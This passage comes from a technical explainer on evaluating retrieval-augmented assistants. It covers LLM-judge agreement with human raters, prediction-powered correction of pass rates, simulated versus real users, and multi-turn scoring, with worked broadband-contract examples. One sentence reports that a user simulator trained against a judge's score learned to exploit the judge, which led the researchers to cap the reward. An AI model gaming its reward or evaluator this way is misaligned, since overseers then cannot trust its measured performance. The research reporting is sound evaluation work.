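The judge looks as good as a second person in the last row only because a pass mark of 0.5 is so low. At a pass mark of 0.9, much smaller differences would matter, and the judge's score differed from Human 1's by more than 0.1 on almost half of the answers. The firm should calculate agreement at the pass mark it intends to use.

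Correlation also does not measure leniency. A judge that scored every answer 0.2 higher than a person did would still have a correlation of 1 with that person. Here the judge was only slightly more lenient, with an average score of 0.76 compared with 0.75 and 0.70 for the two people. GPT-5.1 had also written the answers, and a judge may favour answers from its own model family.

The scores also depended on the judge. On another 80 answers, the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave were within 0.1 of GPT-5.1's only 66 percent of the time, so a firm that changes its judge has to repeat the check.

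### Testing metrics on more than one system

Brabant mainly wanted to test this way of checking metrics against human scores and find its limits, not to pick the best metric. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.85, which is roughly the most an automatic metric could achieve. Brabant then calculated metrics from four open-source libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) and compared them with the raters' average scores.

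Several metrics that compare the answer with the reference answer did well, especially RAGChecker's recall. METEOR, an old measure that mostly matches words, also did surprisingly well. The faithfulness metrics correlated weakly with the human scores. Brabant expected this because these metrics don't use the reference answer, and an answer like System A's can be faithful but wrong. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that the faithfulness judges made mistakes.

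Word-level retrieval recall had a correlation of 0.35 with the human scores of the answers, while document-level recall had a correlation of only 0.05. Some of the documents have more than 10,000 words, so retrieving the right one is weak evidence that the answer will be good.

RAGChecker's claim recall is a retrieval metric, but its correlation with the human scores of the answers was close to 0.7, twice that of word-level recall. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could explain this, and suggests that the metric partly measures how easy the question is.

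Brabant illustrates the danger with an imagined metric that ignores the answer and scores only the difficulty of the question. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with the human scores. But it would give every system the same score, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Suppose the raters give System A a 5 for a question about the shop's opening hours and a 2 for the question about the price rise. A difficulty metric that also gives 5 and 2 matches the raters perfectly. But it would also give System B a 2 for the price rise, even though B's answer contains the right rule.

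Brabant's study can't separate the quality of a metric from the difficulty of the questions because it tested only one system. It can still rule out metrics that don't correlate with the human scores. To find good ones, the evaluator needs at least two systems that answer the same questions, and can then calculate the correlation in two ways:

- Average each system's scores over all the questions, and compare the metric's averages with the human averages.
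- For each question, compare the metric's scores for the different systems with the human scores, and then average these correlations over the questions.

Calculating agreement within each question is better at separating good metrics from bad ones, according to two studies that Brabant cites. It also removes most of the effect of question difficulty, since all the systems answer the same question. With only two systems, it amounts to checking whether the metric and the people prefer the same answer, as Es and colleagues did for answer relevance.

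More systems mean more labelling. Two people scoring three systems on 96 questions must give 576 scores. The result also depends on which systems the evaluator chooses, since a metric that separates a good retriever from a terrible one may not separate two good ones. The broadband firm should use the systems it is considering.

Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 labelled answers are too few for this purpose, since they were comparing the faithfulness of 122 versions of a RAG system. In a further test, they paired answers with similar faithfulness scores from 12 of the versions and had two language models choose the more faithful answer in each pair. The models called 79 percent of the pairs a tie. The ranking of the 12 versions based on the remaining choices had a correlation of −0.36 with the ranking by Ragas' scores. With so many ties, the negative correlation is weak evidence,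 but the results suggest that small differences in a judge's scores may disappear or reverse under another method.

### Correcting the judge's average

People can label only a few hundred answers, while a judge can label thousands but makes systematic errors. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the two. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's labels on a small set:

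$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, $n$ is the number that people have labelled too, $f$ is the judge's label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $Y_j$ is the human label. The 95 percent confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

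where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the judge's labels and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences. When $N$ is large, the first term is tiny, and the width of the interval depends mostly on how often the judge and the people disagree.

Suppose people at the broadband firm label 200 answers and pass 160 of them. From these labels alone, the estimated pass rate is 0.80 ± 0.055. The firm also has an LLM judge label another 2,000 answers. The table compares two possible judges, X and Y.

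| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Passes an answer that people fail | 24 of 200 | 9 of 200 |
| Fails an answer that people pass | 8 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Agreement with people | 84% | 94% |
| Judge's pass rate on 2,000 answers | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average human-minus-judge difference | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.82 ± 0.056 | 0.82 ± 0.037 |

For Judge X, the average difference is (8 − 24)/200 = −0.08, so the estimate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. The variance of the differences is 32/200 − 0.08² = 0.154, which gives 0.00077 when divided by 200. The judge's 2,000 verdicts add only 0.9 × 0.1/2,000 = 0.000045. The square root of the sum is 0.0285, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 0.056. Even with these 2,000 verdicts, the interval is no narrower than the one from the 200 human labels alone. With Judge Y, it is as narrow as if people had labelled more than 400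 answers.

The correction still matters with Judge X because the uncorrected pass rate would be far too high. From the judge's 2,000 labels alone, the firm would report 0.90 ± 0.013, a narrow interval that lies entirely above the corrected one.

A refinement called power tuning multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 0.5, which is close to the best value for Judge X, the estimate becomes 0.81 ± 0.050, about the same improvement as adding 40 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.19 for Judge X and 0.65 for Judge Y.

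The correction works only if the labelled answers represent the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume the evaluator chose which answers to label without regard to earlier results. If the firm labelled only answers that customers had complained about, it would measure the judge's errors on unusually bad answers and use those errors to correct the results for ordinary ones.

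### What the correction has achieved in practice

Martinon and colleagues used prediction-powered inference with power tuning on the investment fund's assistant. They asked it 121 questions 20 times each, because its answers varied between runs. People labelled 420 sentences for support and 88 answers for relevance, and GPT-4o labelled more than 10,000 sentences and 1,600 answers.

The judge added almost nothing. The table shows how many human labels would have given the same precision without it.

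| Topic | Support: actual labels | Support: equivalent labels | Relevance: actual labels | Relevance: equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 140 | 156 | 29 | 32 |
| IT | 141 | 142 | 30 | 30 |
| Human resources | 139 | 162 | 29 | 29 |

In human resources, GPT-4o agreed with people about relevance 59 percent of the time, slightly less than the 61 percent expected from random labels with the same pass rates. In IT, people rated only 32 percent of the answers fully relevant, while GPT-4o gave that rating to about twice as many.

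Martinon and colleagues then simulated better judges, using 140 human labels and a pass rate of 0.8. The judge had to agree with people 93 percent of the time to narrow the interval from ±7 points to ±4, the same precision as 375 human labels alone. They note that writing a prompt that achieves this agreement can take longer than labelling more answers. A current model might reach 93 percent more easily than GPT-4o, but the firm would still need human labels to check.

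von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, got a similar result with a different statistical model that also corrects for a judge's errors. They tested three generators with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Adding 5,000 judged answers to 200 labelled ones narrowed the interval for one generator's share of correct answers only from 0.125 to 0.115.

This was because the judge passed between 32 and 43 percent of the answers marked wrong. But some of those answers may have been right, since an answer was marked correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including capitals and articles. A judge that accepted a correct answer in different words would therefore be counted as mistaken, and its measured accuracy would be too low.

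The study also found a way to reduce human labeling. It estimated how often the generator behaved properly, which meant answering correctly if the retriever had found the evidence and declining to answer if it hadn't. A simple text search can detect a refusal, so when retrieval fails, nobody has to check whether the answer is correct. For example, System A's retriever missed P3 and the generator answered anyway, so it misbehaved even if its answer was correct. For one generator, labeling only retrieval gave 66 percent as much information per answer as labeling both retrieval and correctness would have, while labeling only correctness gave 29 percent.

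Another way to save labels is to use the same ones for several systems. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, did this in one of the first uses of prediction-powered inference for RAG. ARES has three stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the firm's own documents, including deliberately wrong ones.
2. These examples train three small judges, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance.
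3. The judges score every system, and 150 to 300 human labels correct the results.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that ARES, using 300 labels, ranked systems better than labelling a sample of 150 answers from each of nine systems, which took 1,350 labels. But the nine were mock systems, which the researchers made by mixing right and wrong examples so that the success rates ran from 70 to 90 percent in steps of 2.5 points. The wrong examples mostly came from random passages and answers, which are easier to spot than a plausible error such as a wrong fee.

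ARES also ranked real combinations of three retrievers and three generators, plus one older RAG model, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. In other tests, judges trained on English questions ranked systems in other languages poorly, with a τ of 0.33, and fewer than 150 labels were not enough.

Sharing labels between systems is risky because a judge may be more lenient with one system than another. Von Däniken and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. On questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, the judge reversed the order of the three generators:

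| Generator | Correct answers | Answers the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.9% | 52% |
| Gemma3 12B | 31.5% | 55% |
| Apertus 8B | 30.4% | 57% |

The figures for correct answers come from the paper's main results. Its table of judge errors lists 21 percent correct answers for all three generators, which is inconsistent with the error rates in the same table. With either set of figures, the judge gave Apertus an unwarranted five-point lead. Applying the same correction to all three generators would lower their pass rates equally and leave the incorrect ranking unchanged.

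Statistical tests don't correct for a judge that favors one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge passes 82 percent of one system's answers and 85 percent of the other's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. With 2,000 answers from each, the difference would be significant under the usual test. Arawjo shows this happening with a real judge whose agreement with people counted as "substantial". The judge produced a highly significant difference where none existed, even though the simulated researchers had used several judges, a separate validation set and two human raters.

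Arawjo also found that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false result is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with few random errors scores so consistently that even a slight bias toward one system produces a statistically significant difference. The solution is to apply prediction-powered inference to the comparison between systems itself. Arawjo's free software, *evalstats*, does this for nine common tests, but gives no results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

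Fifteen labels are enough for the calculation but far too few to tell similar systems apart. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a way to calculate the number of human labels needed for a given precision, and recommends leaving subjects such as safety and mental health to experts. The broadband firm should label a random sample of answers from each system it is comparing, using the same questions for every system if possible, and correct the judge's score for each system separately.

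## Building a simulated user and comparing it with real users

The broadband firm can have a language model play the customer in its test conversations, but the model's prompt has to settle five things.

| Part | What it settles | For the broadband customer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the user wants to come away with | Whether leaving costs money, and how much |
| Knowledge | Which facts the user has, and which it keeps back until they matter | The price has gone up; the letter came five weeks ago |
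| Persona | How the user writes and behaves | Busy, brief, not good with contract terms |
| Reply rule | How the next message follows from the system's last answer | If the answer mentions a deadline, ask whether it has passed |
| Stopping rule | When the user ends the conversation | When the customer believes the question is settled, or gives up |

A simulated user needs to hold back some facts, because a conversation is only useful if the two sides know different things. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) note in *SimulatorArena* that an assistant with all the user's information could finish the task without a conversation. In a RAG test, the documents contain the rules and the customer knows the circumstances. A simulated user whose prompt contains P3 may quote the rule the retriever was supposed to find. If it gives every circumstance in its first message, the test is again a single question.

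Balog and Zhai want simulated users to vary and to include occasional outliers, because testing only with average users misses the cases a system handles badly.

The reply rule should allow for people who change their minds. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread 414 maths, coding, database and tool-use tasks over several messages. Eight models solved 55 percent of them on average. When the user also suggested a change and then withdrew it, the figure fell to 47 percent, although the right answer did not change. When the conversation instead included two clarifying questions that changed nothing, the figure was 51 percent, so about half of the loss comes from the extra conversation and the rest from the withdrawn suggestion. None of these tasks required looking things up in documents, but a customer could easily ask about a cheaper plan, drop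 the idea and go back to cancelling.

A stopping rule that makes the simulated user leave too early cuts off a system that was about to ask the right question. Waiting for the correct answer is also unrealistic, because the simulated user would have to know that answer already, and customers don't. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check the stopping rule separately. Nine people read logged conversations that began with an ambiguous question, along with the circumstances the simulated user had left out, and judged whether a person in that position would have stopped there.

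### Where the goal comes from

The source of the goal decides what the firm can score afterwards.

Many tests use questions written from the system's own documents. *MH-RAG-DIVE* selects several related passages and has a language model write a question that needs all of them. From P2 and P3, it might ask what cancelling costs five weeks after a price rise. The evaluator already knows which passages the retriever should return, so measuring recall needs no extra marking, and the reference answer comes from the same text. However, every question made this way has an answer in the collection, so the test can't show whether the system declines to answer when it should. The questions are also likely to borrow the passages' words. If a simulated customer writes "free of charge" because P3 does, a word index will look better than it is.

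An evaluator can also split an existing question into clues and keep its reference answer, as Handa and Azad did. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the clues could come in any order. Handa and Azad needed a fixed order because their questions form chains in which a later clue refers back to "that person" or "that film". They also had to tighten their rules after the model that split the questions put intermediate answers into the clues. It sometimes turned a clue into a question, such as who voices Glenn Quagmire, which would have led the system through the chain step by step. They wanted the clue to describe the film's creator as the person who voices Quagmire instead. This kind of simulated user only gives information and doesn't object to a wrong answer, lose patience or change its mind.

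The third source is a user profile with an information need. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) gives its simulated searcher background statements about a person, something that person wants to find out, the conversation so far, and a changing state of satisfaction, frustration and patience. This source is closest to how real enquiries arise, and it allows for needs that no document meets. But nobody knows in advance which passages are relevant or what the right answer is. Zerhoudi and colleagues could score retrieval only because NIST's assessors had already judged passages for the same conversations in TREC's Interactive Knowledge Assistance Track (iKAT).

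| Source of the goal | Easy to score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the collection | Retrieval and correctness | Questions no page answers; customers' own wording |
| A full question split into clues | The final answer, against the same reference as the whole question | Reactions to the system's answers |
| A profile and an information need | Faithfulness and answer relevance, which need no reference | A right answer known in advance |

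The broadband firm can combine them by drawing goals from its passages, restating each one as a customer's situation, and adding goals from real enquiries that no page covers, such as whether a flatmate can take over the contract. For these added goals, the system should reply that it can't find a rule.

### A specification for the broadband customer

The prompt could read as follows.

> Goal: You want to leave your broadband contract. Find out whether you can leave now and what you will have to pay.
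>
> What you know: Your price has gone up. You got the letter about it five weeks ago. You have seven months left on the contract, and the line has been active for over a year.
>
> What you keep back: Mention only the price rise at first. Give the date of the letter if you are asked or if the answer contains a deadline. Mention the seven months if you are asked or if the answer contains a monthly fee.
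>
> What you don't know: You don't know the firm's rules. Don't guess them, and don't invent facts about yourself.
>
> Persona: You are busy and a little annoyed. Write one short sentence at a time, usually under 15 words, with no greeting and no thanks. Don't use contract terms unless the other side has used them.
>
> Replying: React to the last answer. If it is unclear, say so. If it asks for something you have already said, point that out. If it doesn't help, rephrase your question once.
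>
> Stopping: End the conversation when you believe you know what you will have to pay, after two unhelpful answers in a row, or after eight messages. Then state in one line what you now believe.

The firm keeps the right outcome in a separate record that the simulated user can't see. The 30 days are over, so the customer has to pay 7 × 15 = 105 euros, and the answer needs P2 and P3. The firm scores task success by comparing the customer's last line with the record.

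Testing with this customer alone would overrate System A. It ignores the rule about price rises and quotes 15 euros a month, which happens to be right for someone who missed the deadline. The firm should therefore run the same specification again with one fact changed, so that the letter came ten days ago. Cancelling is then free for another 20 days, but System A would lead the customer to believe it costs 105 euros.

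Several lines of the prompt are there because language models don't do these things unasked. On iKAT, Zerhoudi and colleagues' model averaged 37.5 words per message when they only asked it to play a search user, while human messages averaged 12.8. Experiments with real people are needed to tell whether such instructions are enough.

### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. In this benchmark, a customer asks the AI agent of an airline or a shop to change a booking or return goods. The instructions and the agent, GPT-5.2, stayed the same. Three separate groups each worked through all 165 tasks, and the researchers also ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks.

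To summarise the comparison, they built an index of resemblance, the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how the customer hands out information, how it seeks clarification, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each behavioural score averages several measured habits, and each habit gets

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

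where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the figure for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 48. The remaining two scores compare the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, and the ratings that both gave the agent.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

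People were much terser than the simulated customers. They used three words or fewer in 29 percent of their messages, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer is a man who wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a name and a postcode, got an error, tried again with a user name, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o introduced itself in full sentences and finished in three. Simulated customers also accused the agent of incompetence less often and were quicker to suggest workarounds. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. Its highest success rate with one of these models was 77.8 percent, compared with 63.6 percent with people.

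The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate each conversation, and compared its ratings with those participants gave in a survey afterward. On a three-point scale for how human-like the agent seemed, GPT-5.1's average was 1.11 points higher than participants', more than half the scale's range. Its overall ratings were higher by 18 percent of the scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than participants did. The inflation therefore concerns how the conversation felt, and a firm shouldn't report a simulated user's satisfaction as that of a real customer.

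τ-bench's own measure of success, which checks the final state of a database, agreed poorly with people too. They judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. That doesn't make the participants right. Some tasks in the benchmark have faults, and a customer can be satisfied with a wrong result, as someone who believed System A would be. But a check that accepts only one outcome can also fail a conversation that ended well in a different way, so the broadband firm's record should list every acceptable outcome.

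The human data has weaknesses. Participants were playing a role and had no booking of their own at stake. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which people role-played badly. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, the model rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. This filter may have removed some of the most awkward customers, in which case the real gap is larger.

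### When the average looks right

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o as the agent, and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They picked 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five trial runs with a simulated customer the agent had completed successfully, from none at the hardest level to all five at the easiest.

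That design fixes the agent's average success with simulated customers at 50 percent. With American participants it was 45.2 percent, which looks close. Level by level, the match is much worse:

- On the tasks that the agent had never solved for a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people.
- On the tasks that it had solved 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent.

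The average gap per level, weighted by the number of conversations, was 15.1 points, and the errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. Some of the gap at the hardest level comes from selection. When a task fails five times in a row, bad luck is probably part of the reason, so new attempts would succeed more often with or without a person. Selection doesn't explain the shortfall at the 60 percent level.

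The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. The firm would not have seen these differences by testing with a simulated customer that writes like neither group. Differences in success between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

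Seshadri and colleagues also changed only the model that played the customer and reran all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. The newer model's training data may have included the benchmark, so the nine-point difference may not come entirely from how it behaves as a customer. Even so, comparing two agents would require using the same simulator for both, and a difference of a few points between them could disappear with a different simulator.

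Testing with simulated customers can also mislead a firm about why conversations fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They held the agent alone responsible for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with real customers. Real customers caused most of the failures in their conversations through misunderstandings or by following only part of the instructions. A firm that tested only with simulators would spend its time on the agent's mistakes and might never learn that customers misread its questions.

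### A more favourable result

Dou and colleagues are more optimistic about replacing people with simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine language models, either on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or a blog post. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants, and used a separate GPT-4o prompt to rate them.

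The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups per task. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare the order of the groups by average rating from simulated and real users. With a plain prompt for the simulated user, the correlation was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the user to the prompt raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents and a human one 5.33 dollars.

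The most useful kind of profile depended on the task. In tutoring, a description of how the person interacts worked best, including details such as message length and how often they ask for clarification. In writing, the full profile worked better, including what the person wanted from the document. Spelling and grammar habits alone made little difference. The model followed its instructions on how to interact less reliably as the profile contained more information.

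These correlations have two limits. First, a language model wrote each profile from the real conversation of the person it described, so the simulated user already had a lot of information about how that person had behaved. The broadband firm could build such profiles only for customers whose chats it already has. Second, participants gave nearly all the assistants similar ratings for writing, and the exceptions were two weak models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. Much of the correlation may come from telling those two from the rest. The high rank correlations in TREC's relevance tests drew the same objection.

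All three studies found that a language model with a plain prompt is more polite than real users. Zhou and colleagues and Dou and colleagues also found it too wordy, but in Seshadri and colleagues' study its messages were about as long as people's. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which collected parallel conversations from people and simulated users in almost the same setting, reports significant differences and some consistent behaviour. The studies seem to disagree on whether simulators can replace people, mostly because they measure different things. Dou and colleagues test whether a simulator ranks assistants correctly, while Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues test whether an agent would succeed as often with people as with simulated users. A simulator that added ten points to every system's success rate would still rank the systems correctly, but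 it would overestimate how often each one succeeds with people.

A reasonable simulator may be enough for the firm to choose between System A and System B if they differ clearly. But to tell its managers what share of customers will get the right fee, the firm needs to test with people. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many systems with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

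### Attempts at better simulators

The simplest remedy is a better prompt, but the results are mixed. To address the faults they had found, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to people's 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from people's 6 percent, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Dou and colleagues' profiles worked better, perhaps because each described one actual person, while Zhou and colleagues' prompt gave the same instructions for every customer.

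*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault, which is that simulated users forget their goals. It keeps the user's tasks in a stack, separate from the conversation. Before writing each message, the model decides whether to add a task on top, remove a finished one, change one or leave the stack alone. If the broadband system asks for a customer number, the model adds "give the number" to the top of the stack. Once the simulated customer has given it, the model removes that task and returns to the question about the fee.

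A language model judged how well the simulated user kept to its instructions, and combined four pass rates into a score from 0 to 100. On the shop tasks, with the largest model the researchers tested, the score rose from 73.1 for the benchmark's ordinary simulator to 91.3. Across the models compared, simulated users broke one of their constraints in 22 percent of conversations, down from 45 percent. A small model that the researchers trained to work this way scored 85.8 at a much lower cost.

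Zheng and colleagues also counted "illusory successes", in which the agent succeeded although the simulated user broke its own rules, for example by giving away hidden information. These made up 48 to 61 percent of all successes with the five older methods and still 34 percent with ARGUS, so a firm should check the simulated user's side of a successful conversation before counting it. The study did not compare ARGUS with real customers, and a simulated user that follows the script perfectly but writes in long, polite paragraphs could score well. ARGUS also needs a goal that breaks down into definite tasks, which the broadband specification has but someone browsing for general information doesn't.

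Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train for resemblance instead. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads a person's earlier messages and writes that person's next one. A larger model then sees the generated message next to the real one and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7, where a higher score means that the generated message looks more like the person's own. The training reward is

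$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 is there because a message that looks far more human than the real one is probably exploiting a weakness in the judge, which the researchers saw happen in early runs.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message out of each pair. On chat conversations, people chose the trained model's message as the real one 57 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a version trained only to imitate examples. On Reddit comments, the figures were 50 and 41 percent. But a model trained to match the content of the real message did just as well on Reddit, at 52 percent. Participants compared single messages, so the result doesn't show that the model can pursue a goal through a whole conversation, or that a test with it would predict real success rates better.

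Zerhoudi and colleagues compared prompting with training in a search setting. They trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured how often it ranked a random pair of one real and one simulated message correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. No prompt they tried brought this below about 0.85, even when it included real messages as examples and produced messages of the right length. Training a small model on real messages brought it to 0.45. Three people who read whole dialogues recognised the ordinary simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials. They recognised the trained one in only 4 to 11, well below the 15 expected from guessing, so they mostly mistook it for the real user. The "real" messages came from the organisers of the TREC track, not from the logs of a live system, so they are a stand-in for customers' messages.

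These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose four specially trained simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, all below the best general models. The researchers attribute this to small models failing to follow complicated role-playing instructions. Writing like a customer and sticking to a customer's goal are different abilities, and the methods above each improve mainly one of them. Training also makes a simulator harder to adjust. Balog and Zhai describe a trade-off in which models fitted to real behaviour tend to predict it better but are harder to interpret. The firm can change one line of a prompt to get a more patient customer, but it can't adjust trained weights so easily.

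### How much applies to questions about documents

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of conversation.

| Study | What the user was doing | Did the system search documents? | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Changing bookings and orders | No | 451 people did the same tasks |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Changing and returning orders | No | About 40 people in most groups |
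| Dou and colleagues | Learning maths, writing documents | No | 107 people had the conversations |
| Zheng and colleagues | Changing and making bookings and orders | No | Researchers checked the judge only |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatting, commenting on Reddit | No | 360 people compared messages |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Searching for information | Yes | Three people read dialogues |

Only Zerhoudi and colleagues worked with retrieval, and they scored the retrieved passages rather than written answers. None of the six studies had real and simulated users query the same RAG system and compared the answers they got. *RAG-DIVE* tests RAG systems with simulated users but does not compare those users with real ones.

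Simulated users were too polite and wordy in shopping, tutoring, writing and search, so the firm should expect the same in its own tests, though the effect could be quite different there. A shop's agent needs an order number, and the customer's phrasing doesn't matter. In a RAG system, the customer's words often become the search query. If a simulated customer writes a full sentence about cancelling after a price rise, where a real one would write "Am I too late?", retrieval becomes much easier. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an untrained simulator overstated retrieval quality by 0.136 nDCG on conversations where real queries found little.

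The firm's best source of evidence is its own chat logs. It can use half of them to adjust the simulator's prompt and the other half to check whether simulated messages match real ones in length, politeness and the number of facts customers give in their first message. Then it can ask a few dozen people who don't know its rules to pursue the same goals with both systems. If they do better with the same system as the simulated customers did, the firm has some reason to trust the simulator for the next comparison of that kind.

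## Applying the metrics to a simulated conversation

The metrics so far score one question at a time, with its passages and answer. In a conversation, a later message may mean little without the earlier ones, and the customer may leave before the useful answer arrives. In the version of the broadband example where the customer's letter came ten days ago, cancelling is free. The simulated customer mentions the price rise only in the second message, and a single system gives both answers from the first section.

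| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Can I cancel, and what does it cost?" | "It's because you put the price up." |
| Passages | P2, P4, P1 | P3, P2, P4 |
| Answer | A: "Yes, you can cancel, and it costs 15 euros for each month left." | B: "You can cancel free within 30 days of the notice. Your deposit is refunded in five working days." |

### What an evaluator has to add to the log

The second message isn't a question, so the questions guessed for answer relevance are unlikely to resemble it closely. From answer B, a model might guess "How long can I cancel for free?", which is not much like "It's because you put the price up." Katsis and colleagues concluded for this reason that answer relevance doesn't suit conversations. Context precision has a similar problem, because a judge can't easily tell whether P3 helps to answer a remark.

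The evaluator therefore needs a standalone version of each message. For turn 2, this could be "Can I cancel because of the price rise, and what does it cost?", which adds only what the conversation already contains. A version such as "Can I cancel free of charge within 30 days of a price rise?" adds too much, because it contains the rule the system is supposed to find.

*Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović, 2026) describes the same mistake in search queries. When a user corrects the system with "I mean black garlic," a rewriter may turn this into a query about using black garlic in gourmet cooking, which the user never asked about. The paper's rewriter replaces only the words that refer to something earlier and leaves a clear message unchanged. On older test conversations, it ranked passages slightly better than the team's previous rewriter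 (an nDCG@10 of 0.231 against 0.221) but found fewer of the relevant ones (a recall of 0.448 against 0.581). Queries rewritten by hand did better than both, with an nDCG@10 of 0.345 and a recall of 0.588. The new rewriter's lower recall matters for search but not for scoring, where the rewrite only has to preserve the meaning.

The evaluator shouldn't reuse the system's own rewrite. If the system misreads the second message as "Why did the price go up?" and explains the firm's rising costs, the answer will look fully relevant when judged against that rewrite.

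Each turn also needs a reference answer. For turn 2, it is the rule in P3. For turn 1, it depends on what the writer takes into account:

- If the writer uses only P2, the reference is the monthly fee, and answer A is correct.
- If the writer uses all the firm's pages, the reference has three rules: cancelling is free in the first 14 days, costs 15 euros a month after that, and is free for 30 days after notice of a price rise. Answer A contains one of the three.
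- If the writer uses the customer's hidden circumstances, the reference is "free", and answer A is wrong.

The second reference is the fairest for scoring the turn, since the system couldn't have known why the customer was leaving. The third belongs in the separate record the firm uses to check task success.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide which passages count as the context. Suppose the customer next asks, "How long did you say I have?", and the retriever returns only the opening hours. The generator can still answer "30 days" correctly from the conversation, but a judge that reads only the passages from that turn will find the claim unsupported. Katsis and colleagues count an answer as faithful if either the passages or the earlier turns support it. This is fairer, but if the customer asks about the deposit again and the system repeats the promise in answer B, the earlier answer counts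 as support. Counting the passages from all turns so far, but not the system's own earlier answers, avoids both problems.

### A pipeline that writes its own reference answers

*RAG-DIVE* produces the standalone questions and reference answers while the conversation is running. It has three components, each a prompted language model:

1. **The simulated user** reads a role, one document from the system's collection and the system's last answer. It writes the next message along with a standalone version, a reference answer and a label for the type of question (follow-up, clarification, correction or comparison).
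2. **The validator** checks that the message depends on the conversation and fits the document, that the standalone version means the same and makes sense alone, that the document supports the reference answer, and that the label is right. If a check fails, the validator gives a reason and the simulated user rewrites the turn.
3. **The evaluator** scores faithfulness, context precision, context recall and correctness for each turn, using the standalone question. It then reads the whole conversation and scores two more things: forgetfulness, where 0 is best, and context retention, where 1 is best.

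All the evaluator's verdicts are yes or no, and each score is the share of yeses.

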